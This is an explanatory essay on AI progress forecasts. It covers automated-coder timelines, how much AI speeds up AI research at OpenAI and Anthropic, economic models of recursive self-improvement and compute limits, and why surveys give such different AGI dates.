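The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tries to use test results to forecast when AI could do a real job. Its model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the about three months between the start of 2026 and that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

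The original model converts METR's time horizons into the computing power, adjusted for better methods, that an automated coder would need. The forecaster has to choose how long a time horizon on METR's tasks is enough, and can use that choice to allow for the gap between tests and jobs. A forecaster who thinks real work is much messier than the tests can require a time horizon of years instead of months. As long as the trend holds, each doubling of the requirement makes the forecast later by the time the horizon takes to double.

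The forecast for *AI 2027* had dealt with the gap more directly. One of its methods estimated when AI would master a set of research tests, then added time for everything the tests left out, including large codebases and work without outside feedback. The last item is close to the checking claim, but the forecasters treated it as a delay of limited length. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added evidence on how much AI speeds up people's work and on companies' revenue, both of which depend less on tidy tasks, and its dates became slightly earlier.

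An automated coder would not have to be an AGI. In the model, "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, is a separate, later stage. The length of that stage depends on how much of AI research a machine can learn to do.

### When AI does the research on AI

The accounts diverge most over what happens when AI automates AI research. If developers lack skilled labour, automated researchers could soon solve the remaining problems, including the learning method. If they lack chips or real-world data, the automated researchers will mostly wait for experiments to finish. If they lack ways to check results, the automated researchers will improve whatever they can measure.

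In 2025, the research organisation Forethought described the most dramatic possibility, in which a system that handled all of AI development would quickly build a better system, which would do the same, and progress would become extremely fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. OpenAI also claims to have reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of their own, but only a tiny share of the agents' output was high-level planning.

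That division of labour fits the view that deciding what to do is harder to automate than doing it. But OpenAI's researchers may also do the planning themselves because they want control, or because planning takes fewer words than writing code. Some evidence suggests that models are improving at such decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, of AI research decisions made by researchers and models. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

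The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws a sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's measurements. Without human help, the agents completed 86% of the tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that their time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026. Converting GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index into a METR time horizon gives about 4 hours, or 16 times as long. If both time horizons doubled every four months, research at OpenAI would be 16 months behind the tests. Naam sees no sign that the 15-minute horizon is growing, because July's results were close to the average for the whole period.

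OpenAI reads the same data more favourably and reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. Its researchers also began to hand over longer and higher-level tasks, so tasks of the same length may have become harder. An intervention does not always mean that the agent failed. The researcher may have changed her mind or remembered something she forgot to mention, which would be a difficulty in conveying what she wanted. The comparison still suggests that forecasts based on METR's tasks overstate how long AI can do real research alone.

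### How strong the feedback loop is

Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback from better AI to better research would have to be to keep speeding up progress without more people or chips. Their rough calculation can be put in three steps:

1. Doubling the efficiency of methods, so that a given result takes half the computing power, raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 4.5 points.
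2. Ideas get harder to find, so research effort also has to double to keep methods improving at the same rate.
3. The better model must therefore double research effort by itself, which works out at about 15% more effort for every point on the index.

They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. Models had gained 16 points since coding agents first appeared, so the fourfold gain works out to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of methods raises research effort by only 48%, so the loop cannot sustain itself.

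Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With these figures, the same calculation gives 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to become about four to seven times as strong. Naam's own estimate is five to ten times. However, all these figures are averages over the past, and the effect of each new point appears to be growing. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calculation was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

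A self-sustaining loop might still improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed for AI research from the broad ones needed in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. They expect the largest gains in work that is easy to verify, such as software and mathematics, and slower progress in messier fields. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, similarly argues that automated AI research would be limited by how much real-world feedback it could get. This is the most modern version of the checking claim, and it is compatible with very fast progress in AI laboratories.

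Only some AI research is easy to check. An agent can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new network design works at full size may take an expensive training run. If AI speeds up only the measurable part, progress can accelerate briefly and then stall. Suppose training involves two processes that each cost 50 units. Making one of them ten times cheaper cuts the total from 100 to 55, and making it free would cut the total only to 50.

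In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours, at a cost of about $2,500. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people would have achieved about a 4% improvement for the same money.

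Dwarkesh Patel expects this to change soon. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have suddenly become very good at, where persistence brings many easy gains. Marcus replies in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that AGI needs new ideas, and that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. Patel is right that much of AI research consists of trying things and measuring the result. But his analogy is weakest for choosing a research direction, because researchers have no equivalent of a proof checker to reveal a bad choice within minutes.

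*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth from AI improving itself is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that forecasters have neglected the time it takes to produce each generation. If building and training a new model takes four months, there can be only three generations a year, however capable each one is.

### Whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

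Automated researchers would greatly increase the supply of research labour, but not of chips for experiments. How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at about 2.6 in one model and about zero in another. The table shows research output, starting from 1, if labour grows and computing power stays the same. It gives the two inputs equal weight and includes σ = 0.5 as an intermediate value.

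| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 |

If σ, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, is 2.6, a hundredfold increase in researchers could transform the field. If σ is 0.5, the same increase would not quite double output, and adding even more researchers would achieve almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the published evidence inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If progress would speed up much only with both, computing power could limit automated research.

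### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI's public index shows no such change because it lacks several unreleased models that only METR and Anthropic could include.

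METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup. This counts against the view that progress can speed up only if computing power grows faster. However, developers were still adding chips, and the finding covers computing power used for training, not for experiments. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no major obstacle in methods, computing power or data for the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the work.

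The finding is much weaker evidence about the checking claim, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and an acceleration in narrow abilities alone would produce the same result. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's description of the tasks as "well specified tasks". METR also warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement.

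Outsiders cannot examine the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other companies go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

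The report still changed some forecasts. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that her reading of it and of Anthropic's safety policy suggested AI had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and judges that AI research is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam had concluded in September that AI was far behind it. Mowshowitz compared how much AI speeds up a laboratory's progress, while Naam compared how long AI can do research tasks without help. Both could be right if AI is speeding up research more than the scenario predicted but still relies on people for judgement.

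### Why surveys and forecasts give such different dates

Surveys gather more opinions but seldom include a question about what AI is missing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is strong disagreement with the simplest version of the computing-power account, but a respondent who thinks AI needs a theory of the brain would give the same answer as one who thinks it needs better rewards. "Current approaches" is also vague, because respondents may or may not have counted reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which had only just become widespread.

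In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and Chen and colleagues think it is already here.

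Different definitions of AGI explain part of this range. Chen and colleagues allow an AGI to have weaknesses, whereas the institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Suppose AI masters 90 of 100 such occupations by 2030 and then one more every two years. A forecaster who defines AGI as mastering most of them would give a date before 2030, and one who requires all of them would say 2050, even though both agree on when AI will master each occupation. If the last ten are the ones where success is hardest to check, the claim about checking would hardly affect the earlier date but would explain the entire 20-year delay between 2030 and 2050.

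Small changes in a question's wording can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. The 69-year difference suggests that many researchers think a whole job involves more than its tasks, or that they have no settled view of when AI will be able to do one.
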